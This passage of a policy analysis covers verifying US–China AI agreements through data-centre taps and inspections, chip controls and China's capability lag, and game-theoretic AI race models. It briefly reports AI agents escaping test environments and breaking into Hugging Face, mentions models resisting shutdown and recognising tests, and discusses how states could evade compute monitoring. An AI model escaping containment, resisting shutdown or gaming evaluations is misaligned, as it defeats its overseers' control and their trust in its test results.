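With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96 percent chance of finding a false record if one in a thousand is false, and a 27 percent chance if one in ten thousand is. But if records are spread evenly over the work, cheating at the lower rate amounts to the output of two chips in a cluster of 20,000.

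A determined state would try to avoid the taps, for example by running a secret job and having an employee carry the results out on a disk, or by sending them over a hidden radio link. The design therefore depends on guards, searches and sensors around the building. The state could also do the forbidden work at another site, where taps on the declared cluster would not detect it.

A cheat could also blame a faulty machine. Cankaya points out that a check can fail because of fraud, a software error or a cosmic ray flipping a bit, and the failure alone does not show which. The club needs an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches, with the company disclosing more at each stage, because treating every mismatch as cheating would soon make the agreement collapse, while excusing them all would let cheats go undetected. Inspectors could also cause faults on purpose, each of which can leak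 a tiny amount of information, so Cankaya would cap the number allowed.

Checks like these can deter cheating without being perfect. Cheating is a bad bet when

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If China would gain 30 units of benefit by cheating and lose 100 if caught, a detection chance above 30 percent is enough to deter it. Much of that loss would be the chips or markets that a conditional club could take away. A denial club has already withheld the chips, so it has less left to take away.

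In the earlier calculation of when joining is worthwhile, taps and sealed rooms would reduce the security risk of inspection without requiring other members to take China's word. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools can make rules credible while states and companies keep their secrets. That may be right for a company's code and data, but a general would still worry because inspectors have to know where the chips are.

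The harder obstacle is that much of the system does not exist. Cankaya and colleagues expected a demonstration tap to cost only about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. But they analysed clusters that answer users' requests, and methods for checking training runs are less developed. A training run is difficult to repeat exactly because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines. A club that opened tomorrow could count chips but would have to take much of what they were computing on trust.

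### Safety tests and unreleased models

Open-weight Chinese models are easier for outsiders to check than the most capable American models, which Chinese researchers can test only through services the companies control. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Chinese researchers have asked for access to the systems they are supposed to assess, and that US officials can easily interpret this as a request for sensitive technology.

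A sealed environment could also help here. The company would supply the model, the evaluator would supply the test, and only the score would come out, so the company would not see the questions and the evaluator would not see the weights. This would show that the company had reported its score honestly, but the score could still be misleading if the model recognised the test.

A company could also submit one model and keep a better one for itself or its government, and that hidden lead could become a sudden military advantage. A finished model fits on a few disks, so inspectors cannot find it by searching buildings, but they can look for the computation that produced it. If every declared cluster's time is accounted for, a secret model must have come from an undeclared cluster or evaded the checks.

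The other way to find it is through people. Baker and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and regular interviews with staff, whose value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 200 people know and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. If only 20 know, it falls to 18 percent. It is also 18 percent with 200 people if fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1 percent. (These figures assume that people decide independently, which colleagues rarely do.)

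Intelligence agencies can look for the same secrets without China's permission. But sharing their evidence may expose their sources, and if they don't share it, other members have to take the accusation on trust. A club that cut off China's chip supply on the CIA's word would have trouble convincing Beijing that the rules were fair.

### What safety cooperation could leak

Many American officials worry more about what China would learn than about what inspectors would miss. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four dangers of joint work. It might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets about other things such as power grids, or give the rival a chance to plant a flaw. The paper considers these dangers in four areas of research.

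| Area | Example | Main danger | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Measuring how much computation a run used | Inspectors learn about a site's hardware and security | Less challenging |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A state bends the standard to its own interests | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | A shared research cluster | A partner uses it to build stronger AI | More challenging |
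| Evaluations | Tests of hacking ability | The test shows how to improve the ability | More challenging |

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) instead distinguishes between technical and non-technical subjects. It favours discussing incident reports, risk management and red lines, but advises caution about sharing technical methods. Training a model on human ratings, for example, can make it safer, but can also teach it to follow Communist Party ideology. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to a country short of chips.

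RAND's rule is easy for an official to apply, but it would discourage joint work on taps and chip counters, devices that a club needs and that teach a developer very little. Bucknall and colleagues offer a better test for this purpose, which is whether sharing something would help someone build or use a more dangerous model. They see a risk that one side would hide a back door in a jointly designed device, so they propose publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws in it.

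The United States and China could safely share a form for reporting AI accidents. Both governments would record the date, the kind of failure, the harm done and whether the model had resisted being shut down, but not the model's weights or the prompts that caused the failure. Any US–China incident channel would need such a form. The United States might also learn something from China, because all three of the Chinese AI regulations that RAND examined require some kind of incident reporting.

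CAISI would take a risk if it gave a Chinese laboratory its full test of browser attacks and its methods for getting the best performance out of a model. The test scores each attack by how far it gets, so a developer could use it in training to reward a model for every step towards a working attack. The methods would also help the developer. Bucknall and colleagues recall that simply telling models to "think step by step" once improved their results on many tasks. CAISI could instead share the score that would trigger restrictions and run the test itself in a sealed environment.

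RAND argues that a lead of even a few months may matter, even if Chinese researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway. The average lag of seven months is a rough guide to how much of a lead a leak could give away. A leaked technique gives away a few months at most if Chinese laboratories would soon have found it themselves, but could give away much more if they would not have.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The United States later refused to share them with Pakistan, partly because it feared that a country with safer weapons would keep them closer to launch. A similar argument applies to AI,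 since an army is more likely to use a model it can control.

### Who would sit across the table?

China's nearest counterpart to the American and British testing institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Chinese officials and scientists attended the British AI safety summit of 2023, which gave AI safety more standing in Beijing. A year later the international network of safety institutes started without China, which had no such institute. CnAISDA launched in February 2025, alongside the Paris summit.

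Its Chinese name calls it a research network, which is more accurate. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members:

- Tsinghua University, the main point of contact
- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
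- CAICT, the ministry think tank behind the Chinese industry's safety commitments
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, another think tank under the same ministry

CnAISDA's prominent figures include Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award for computer science, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. They have access to senior officials, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear. CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. It does not test models itself, though several members do, and it cannot order a company to hand one over. Singer and colleagues think this structure let Beijing join the international discussion without choosing one institution to lead on safety at home.

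Other bodies hold the legal power. The Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot off the market, the industry ministry guides standards, and the security ministries and the army have their own interests. The foreign ministry would probably lead any talks, but it cannot direct the others and has little technical expertise. Asia Society concluded in mid-2026 that China still had no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks. A club might therefore get a diplomat's promise and test results from Shanghai without knowing who would stop a dangerous release.

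The United States has much the same problem. CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models, but developers cooperate with it voluntarily and it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations, although its report on GLM-5.2 appeared in July.

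An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up classified tests, mainly of hacking ability, and encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before a release. Participation here is voluntary too. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024, but it has no general authority over AI. No American agency could credibly guarantee to China that a company would obey a club's rules.

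American companies would also have to open their data centres to inspectors. The United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China, so it would have more to inspect. The number of visits would be manageable by the standards of nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. That estimate is probably too low, but it includes many data centres that do no AI work.

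American firms have admitted a rival's inspectors before. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors monitored a Utah plant owned by Hercules, a private company. But they were looking for particular missiles at a plant that made rocket motors, whereas a modern data centre may serve a hospital, a bank and the Defense Department at once. A club could exempt military work, as Trager and colleagues propose, but either government could then move a forbidden training run onto a military base.

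## How far does denying chips hold China back?

For most of 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones, and the gap seems to have widened late in the year. Chip controls probably explain part of that lag, but it is hard to establish how much, because no one can observe how China would have done if it had kept buying chips freely after 2022.

### Measuring the lag

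To measure a capability lag, a tester gives models from both countries the same tasks, then looks for the American model that first did as well as the newest Chinese one. CAISI (2026) did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, using nine sets of tasks in hacking, programming, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It put the results on one scale with a method from school examinations, which gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty:

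chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

On CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's model scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it matched American models only two months old. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing any results, and they included two that the public could not download and train on.

The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78.

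Other estimates cover later models or narrower skills. The British institute's figures come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and two sets of figures for Moonshot's Kimi K3 come from a pseudonymous commentator, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

| Source | Chinese models | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
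| Epoch AI | The best since 2023 | Index of general ability | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Closest American model, GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Epoch's index, preliminary score | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

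The last two rows describe the same model in the same week. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis based 58 percent of its index on short programming problems and agent tasks, and Kimi K3 is good at both. Epoch's index is meant to estimate general ability, and on hard mathematics Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old American model. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded from Kimi K3's high ranking that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. That is true of some kinds of programming. In general ability, thezvi's *On Kimi K3* guessed that the gap was six months, and at least four, while Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggested three to five months.

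Gaps in test scores can't be converted into months of lag. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 percent, the lowest on record and close to the 2.7 percent in Stanford's index. But two models that both score in the nineties on an easy test may be a year apart on a hard one.

All these figures also compare only announced models. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. American developers test models for longer before release than Chinese ones do, and scaling01 thinks this could add another month to the true lag.

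Most published lags are backward lags, which measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are today. Someone preparing for a dangerous Chinese model needs the forward lag, the time until China reaches what American developers have now. scaling01 used the trend in Epoch's index to estimate that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview was announced. That is about twice the backward lag for Kimi K3, partly because Mythos Preview was a large jump.

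Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that no Chinese model remained in Artificial Analysis's top ten on 8 December. The best, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The gap in January was 4 points, but the two figures aren't comparable because Artificial Analysis had since given more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks, where Chinese models do worse. The recent change is better evidence. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 to 18. A run of American releases can widen the gap that much by itself, and a good Chinese release in January could narrow it somewhat.

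### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China's AI industry needs about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips. A separate estimate based on chip supplies is nearly the same, though ChinaTalk says both may be wrong. Chipmakers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide since 2022, so China's share would be about 14 percent, close to the 15 percent that Gomes cites. Google alone holds about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

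The compute gap between individual American and Chinese developers is wider than the gap between the two countries. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

China's own chips fill little of the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, so for now Huawei also relies on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory and on slower substitutes. As the memory shortage eases towards 2030, the chips' weaker performance becomes the main limit, and Epoch expects them to trail Nvidia's by three to four years throughout the decade.

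CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimated 4 percent for 2026, on the generous assumption that Huawei would make two million AI chips that year. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the Ascend 910C, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025).

Nobody has a good count of smuggled chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a thorough search would leave a million chips untraced, which gives a rough ceiling on the number smuggled. If all of them were H100s in China, they would equal about a third of ChinaTalk's figure for the country.

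Rented compute is even more uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents through cloud providers. At the low end, renting would add about a quarter to China's 2.8 million. At the high end, it would more than quadruple the total, and China would be renting most of the compute that US export controls had stopped it from buying as chips. ChinaTalk's estimates of supply and demand agree, which suggests the low end, since demand well above supply would be a sign of heavy renting. But both estimates are rough, so this is weak evidence.

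### Signs that the controls bind

Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). The American rule of 19 November on overseas data centres therefore hits it hard. The company normally leaves about six months between major releases but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

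If the interval between Moonshot's releases doubled, the effect on its lag would depend on how much each model improved. If each model was as good as it would have been on that date anyway, the lag would grow once, by three months, because a company's newest model is on average half an interval old and that average age would rise from three months to six. If each release instead brought only the usual improvement, Moonshot would make half its usual progress and fall another six months behind every year.

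The forecast comes from unnamed people and is about a total cut-off, which has not happened and may not result from the licensing rule. China's lag also depends on its best developer, which may not be Moonshot.

Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One of The Business Times' sources blamed this partly on American safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027, but the model was already late for other reasons. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says matches models three or four times its size.

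The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the same two pressures. Epoch's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Tang Jie of Zhipu had suggested before the rule that the gap with the United States might be widening. Such admissions are somewhat credible because Chinese companies have an incentive to reassure investors. But they also have an incentive to blame an American rule when a product is late.

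Chip rental prices offer some evidence from outside the companies. Renting an Nvidia B300 chip for an hour cost $7.72 at the end of October and $7.19 in late November, a fall of 7 percent. Meanwhile, Asian data centres were seeking American clients to replace Chinese ones. The loss of Chinese customers could explain the lower price, but so could new data centres opening or weaker overall demand for AI.

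The November rule may eventually give researchers the comparison they have lacked, because it affects some Chinese developers more than others. Suppose Moonshot's interval grows from six months to twelve, while a developer that trains mostly on chips inside China sees its interval grow from six to eight. Something that affects both companies, such as better safeguards against distillation, could account for two months of Moonshot's delay, and the rule for the other four. Epoch's lag series doesn't allow such a clear comparison for the earlier controls, because it begins in 2023, after the first of them took effect, and so has no earlier figure to compare with the seven-month average.

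### Ways round a shortage

In July the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier." The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* pointed out that Moonshot, with roughly 300 employees, announced Kimi K3 days later. The release counts against the expectation that the controls would keep China far behind the frontier. It is weaker evidence that China can do without American chips, because Moonshot prefers to rent computing power where those chips are available. Kimi K3 may mostly reflect how many American chips got through the controls before November.

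Better methods reduce the need for chips. Moonshot said Kimi K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Against a rival with ten times the compute, a 2.5-fold gain would leave a fourfold gap if the rival's methods did not improve. But American developers find improvements too, and they can read what Moonshot publishes. Epoch says companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so a developer with fewer chips can test fewer ideas.

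Distillation helps the weaker developer most. Researchers have used about 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) to pass much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, though probably not ten. It works less well for smaller student models. On one mathematics test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent, a 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 percent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9 percent.

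Training on another model's answers also teaches only the skills those answers show. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for hacking help, so Claude's answers would show little of that skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this as a reason why Kimi K3 did so much worse on hacking than on ordinary tests. The British and American testers had switched off the filters on the American models, so they measured abilities that nobody could easily have copied. If that explanation is right, China lags most in the abilities that developers guard. The evidence is thin, though, since the four-to-seven-month lag that UK AISI estimates for hacking is no longer than most estimates of the general lag.

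Chip controls don't directly prevent distillation. American companies have to do that themselves, by detecting suspicious accounts or keeping their best models from the public. If their safeguards and the rental rule tighten in the same months, the next Chinese releases may come late, and no one will be able to tell which change caused the delay.

### Huawei's customers and the unsold H200s

Washington has allowed conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 to China since January 2026, but China has bought very few. In the spring, shipments were held up by unresolved regulatory issues while Beijing promoted domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market had dropped to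 zero.

Chinese developers probably still need American chips, since Huawei makes too few and Chinese companies were meanwhile paying to use Nvidia chips abroad. Beijing seems to have been willing to accept slower AI progress for a while to guarantee Huawei its customers, and paperwork on both sides probably also held up purchases. Whatever the reason, a conditional club would have trouble using the H200 as a reward, because Beijing is unlikely to admit inspectors in exchange for a chip it turned down when no inspectors were required.

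In the short run, manufacturing limits Huawei's AI chip sales more than demand does. Its manufacturer, SMIC, takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished chip, compared with about three at TSMC for similar technology, and more of SMIC's chips are defective. People who argue that the controls backfire, by giving Huawei a captive market and the money to improve, usually cite its AI chip revenue, which Huawei expects to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. But extra orders cannot quickly fix SMIC's production problems while allied governments withhold the best chip-making equipment.

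The argument that controls backfire is stronger over ten years, because money and experience accumulate. But Beijing was subsidising its chipmakers long before October 2022, so some of Huawei's growth would have happened without controls. Epoch thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is much less sure about the years after that.

### Delay versus prevention

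Even on the estimates most favourable to the controls, China reaches each level of ability some months after the United States. What a lag means depends on how fast the technology moves. METR measures this with a time horizon, the length of task, in expert human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure: researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that length. On 20 November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. If both countries keep that pace,

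American horizon ÷ Chinese horizon = 2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6)

Suppose an American model first manages 30-hour tasks in January 2027.

| Lag | American horizon is longer by a factor of | Chinese horizon in January 2027 | China reaches 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 14 hours | May 2027 |
| 7 months | 3.9 | 8 hours | August 2027 |
| 12 months | 10 | 3 hours | January 2028 |

*The 30-hour starting point is illustrative.*

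With a 12-month lag, an American company could give a model 30 hours of programming work, most of a working week, at a time when a Chinese company could give its own model only a morning's worth. That is a large advantage at any one moment, but the Chinese company would have a 30-hour model by January 2028, along with whatever dangers come with it.

This is also what thezvi meant by "the months are denser now." If the horizon doubled every seven months, a seven-month lag would mean a twofold difference in horizon. At the present pace, it means a nearly fourfold difference, so the lag can fall to fewer months while the difference in ability grows.

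Supporters of controls can credit them only with the part of China's lag that they caused. If China is twelve months behind with the controls and would have been seven months behind without them, the controls added five months. They account for the whole year if China would otherwise have been level.

China may progress more slowly than the United States, especially if American companies use their larger stock of chips to run AI that speeds up their research. Suppose China starts seven months behind and its horizon doubles every five months, while the American horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The United States would complete five more doublings in 18 months. China would need 25 months for the same five, so it would reach that level 14 months after the United States.

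Denying chips can also limit how much AI China runs, even after it has an equally good model. With about five times China's compute, the United States could run roughly five copies of the same model for every Chinese one. Estimates of China's lag in months don't measure this difference. The number of copies matters a good deal to an army that wants thousands of agents attacking networks at once, or to a company that wants them doing research, though it makes no difference to a terrorist with one copy of a pathogen-design model.

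### A year's head start

A year is long enough for some defensive work. American companies could use a new model to find flaws in widely used software and have the maintainers fix them before a Chinese developer published the weights of a model equally good at hacking. UK AISI warns that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Power companies and hospitals, which are slow to install fixes, would probably need most of the year. Firms that sell synthetic DNA could start screening orders for sequences that the new model could design. All of this assumes that nobody steals the American model or publishes a similar one in the meantime.

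Within a year, governments could also build some of the inspection tools a conditional club needs, such as a demonstration tap for data-centre cables, though counters built into chips would take longer. In the same time, an American developer could train a much more powerful model, or the Pentagon could put the existing one into weapons.

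## Does excluding China make an AI catastrophe less likely?

A head start over China, even one used for safety work, lowers the risk of catastrophe only if pursuing it does not make China more dangerous in the meantime.

Supporters of denial argue that a lead gives a country time for safety work. In an interview with ChinaTalk soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Amodei gave the example of a country that is two years ahead and spends six months of that lead on safety. Supporters also argue that denial keeps the strongest systems away from a government they distrust. Anthropic argues that democracies have to lead because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms for AI.

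The case for including China is that exclusion might frighten it into doing something dangerous. If China expects to get chips and to see what American developers are doing, it has less reason to cut corners, hide its best model or attack American data centres before it is too late. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* adds that dangers which cross borders need international rules.

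Nobody has measured how much a lead increases caution or how much exclusion increases recklessness. Formal models can't provide those numbers, but they can show which ones matter.

### A race with a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

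A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 minus its enmity if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The table uses the paper's formulas for a race in which skill matters fairly strongly compared with cutting corners (µ = 2).

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
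|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never makes an AI race safer, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Excluding China could therefore lower the risk of catastrophe by removing a competitor, or raise it by making China more hostile.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the result is especially simple. Suppose the leading team chooses safety level *s*. To overtake it, the second team has to cut its own safety to *s* minus the lead, which is then its chance of success. If it accepts defeat, it gets *s* × (1 − enmity). The two options are equally good when

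safety of the leading team = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4. If chip controls raise the lead to 0.3, safety rises to 0.6. But if they also raise enmity to 0.75, it falls back to 0.4. Denial makes this race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. An inclusive club faces the reverse condition: if selling chips to China halves the lead, enmity has to fall by more than half.

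There is some sign that denying China chips does increase hostility. In September 2026 Amodei repeated his call to do this, in an essay that also called for slower AI development. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while trying to hold it back. But official indignation is weak evidence because it is easy to express, and none of this shows that a Chinese developer tested its models less carefully as a result.

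A bigger problem for denial is that the lead in the formula is the gap between first and second place, whoever holds them. A leading American developer's closest rival is now usually another American developer. If China fell from seven months behind to twelve, OpenAI and Anthropic would still put the same pressure on each other.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that one law can bind all the Western companies, but no such law covers both the United States and China. Opponents of American safety laws argue that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, an argument Amodei called "absolutely correct". A longer lead over China would weaken that argument, so denial could make domestic regulation easier to pass, though Congress would still have to pass it.

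The model also ends when the first AI appears, but China would probably build a comparable system some months later, and that system's safety would matter too. Leaving it out makes denial look better than it should.

### A race in which both sides can slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studied a longer contest between two firms that can change speed whenever they like. Its main parts are:

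- **Speed.** Each firm develops at a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, a race. Its capability is the sum of its past progress.
- **Safety threshold.** This is the capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1, so a firm that races will outrun it.
- **Hazard.** While the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is a yearly risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. At or below the threshold there is none.
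- **Payoff.** A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Each firm discounts future profits, so money next year is worth less than money now.

Suppose both firms start level at the safety threshold. They can race permanently, or they can pace, which means advancing together at the speed of safety. Let the discount rate be 0.10 a year and the safety speed 0.4. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, here 0.05 a year. If both pace, profits grow at only 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, but there is no hazard. Assume the hazard of racing is constant. As a multiple of current yearly profit,

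value of pacing = 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5

value of racing = 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05 + hazard)

Permanent joint pacing and permanent joint racing are worth the same when the yearly risk of losing everything is 0.03. Above that, pacing is worth more. The discount rate doesn't affect the comparison because it reduces both values in the same way, so the choice is between 0.03 of extra yearly growth from racing and the yearly risk of losing everything.

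A hazard of 0.03 adds up to a 26 percent chance of disaster over ten years of racing (1 − e^(−0.3)). Firms facing a slightly smaller hazard would still choose to race, because in the model they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

A hazard above 0.03 does not guarantee pacing. Pacing is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own behaviour alone, as long as each can see the other's progress. But racing is also an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds 0.6 × α, which is 0.09 when α is 0.15.

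| Hazard per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Possible equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 16.7 | Racing only |
| 0.02 | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 0.05 | 12.5 | 10.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.10 | 12.5 | 6.7 | Pacing, not permanent racing |

At a hazard of 0.05, both firms would prefer to pace. But a firm that slows down while its rival races loses its lead and soon faces the same danger, because the rival's model is then the one above the threshold. So each may race because it expects the other to. A club is most useful in this case, because an agreement could change what each side expects without changing either side's interests.

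Fudenberg and Koh analyse firms and only suggest in a note that their results might apply to the United States and China. Governments could lose citizens as well as revenue, which gives them more reason than firms to pace development, but they may also have more reason to race if they value military superiority far more than firms value profit.

Good relations alone would not produce restraint in this model. If β fell from 0.10 to 0.08 while α stayed at 0.15, each firm's progress would do less damage to the other. Racing together would then be more profitable, and pacing would require a hazard of at least 0.042 instead of 0.03. So a club that shared markets and technology but did not limit speed might encourage a faster race. Better safety research would have the opposite effect. If safety advanced at 0.6 instead of 0.4, pacing would require a hazard of only 0.02.

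### What each side should know about the other

Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually makes a race more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes pacing harder. Both can be right, because the competitors use information differently in the two models.

In the single-winner race, a team that learns its rival is close has a reason to drop precautions at once, because there is no later round in which to punish it. In the longer contest, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too. The prospect of that response deters cheating, but only if the other firm notices in time.

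Fudenberg and Koh represent secrecy as a fixed delay before an internal model becomes public. During the delay a firm can build a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. With the same numbers as before, their formula gives the longest delay that pacing can survive:

| Hazard per year | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 0.032 | 5 months |
| 0.035 | 13 months |
| 0.05 | 4 years 7 months |
| 0.09 or more | Any |

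A few months of secrecy can make restraint fail if the danger is only just large enough to make restraint worthwhile, but restraint survives poor monitoring if the danger is much larger. The model also assumes that an unreleased system earns nothing and harms nobody. The second assumption is too optimistic. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

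For a club, it therefore matters which facts inspectors reveal. A cable tap that shows a training run stayed below an agreed limit helps each side to trust the other. A league table showing that China is two months behind may only persuade the leader to hurry. (Even this has exceptions. In a two-team race with an enmity of 0.5 and a smaller role for skill, µ = 1, the risk is 56 percent when teams know only their own capabilities and 42 percent when they know everyone's.)

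A denial club has no inspectors in China, and China has none in America. Each side has to rely on spies, public releases and guesswork to judge what the other is doing, so pacing could last only if the hazard was high or the guesses were accurate.

### A leader that waits

Supporters of denial would recognise some of the behaviour in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. A firm that is behind races to draw level, while the leader may stop or slow down so that safety can catch up. The follower's racing adds no danger until it draws level, because the danger in the model depends on the most capable system.

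In one of their examples, the leader is at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower has 0.10. The leader advances only as fast as safety does, here at a speed of 0.5, while the follower races at 1 and catches up after 0.2 units of time. Both then advance at 0.5. The leader has used its whole lead for safety, much as Amodei proposes to use part of America's.

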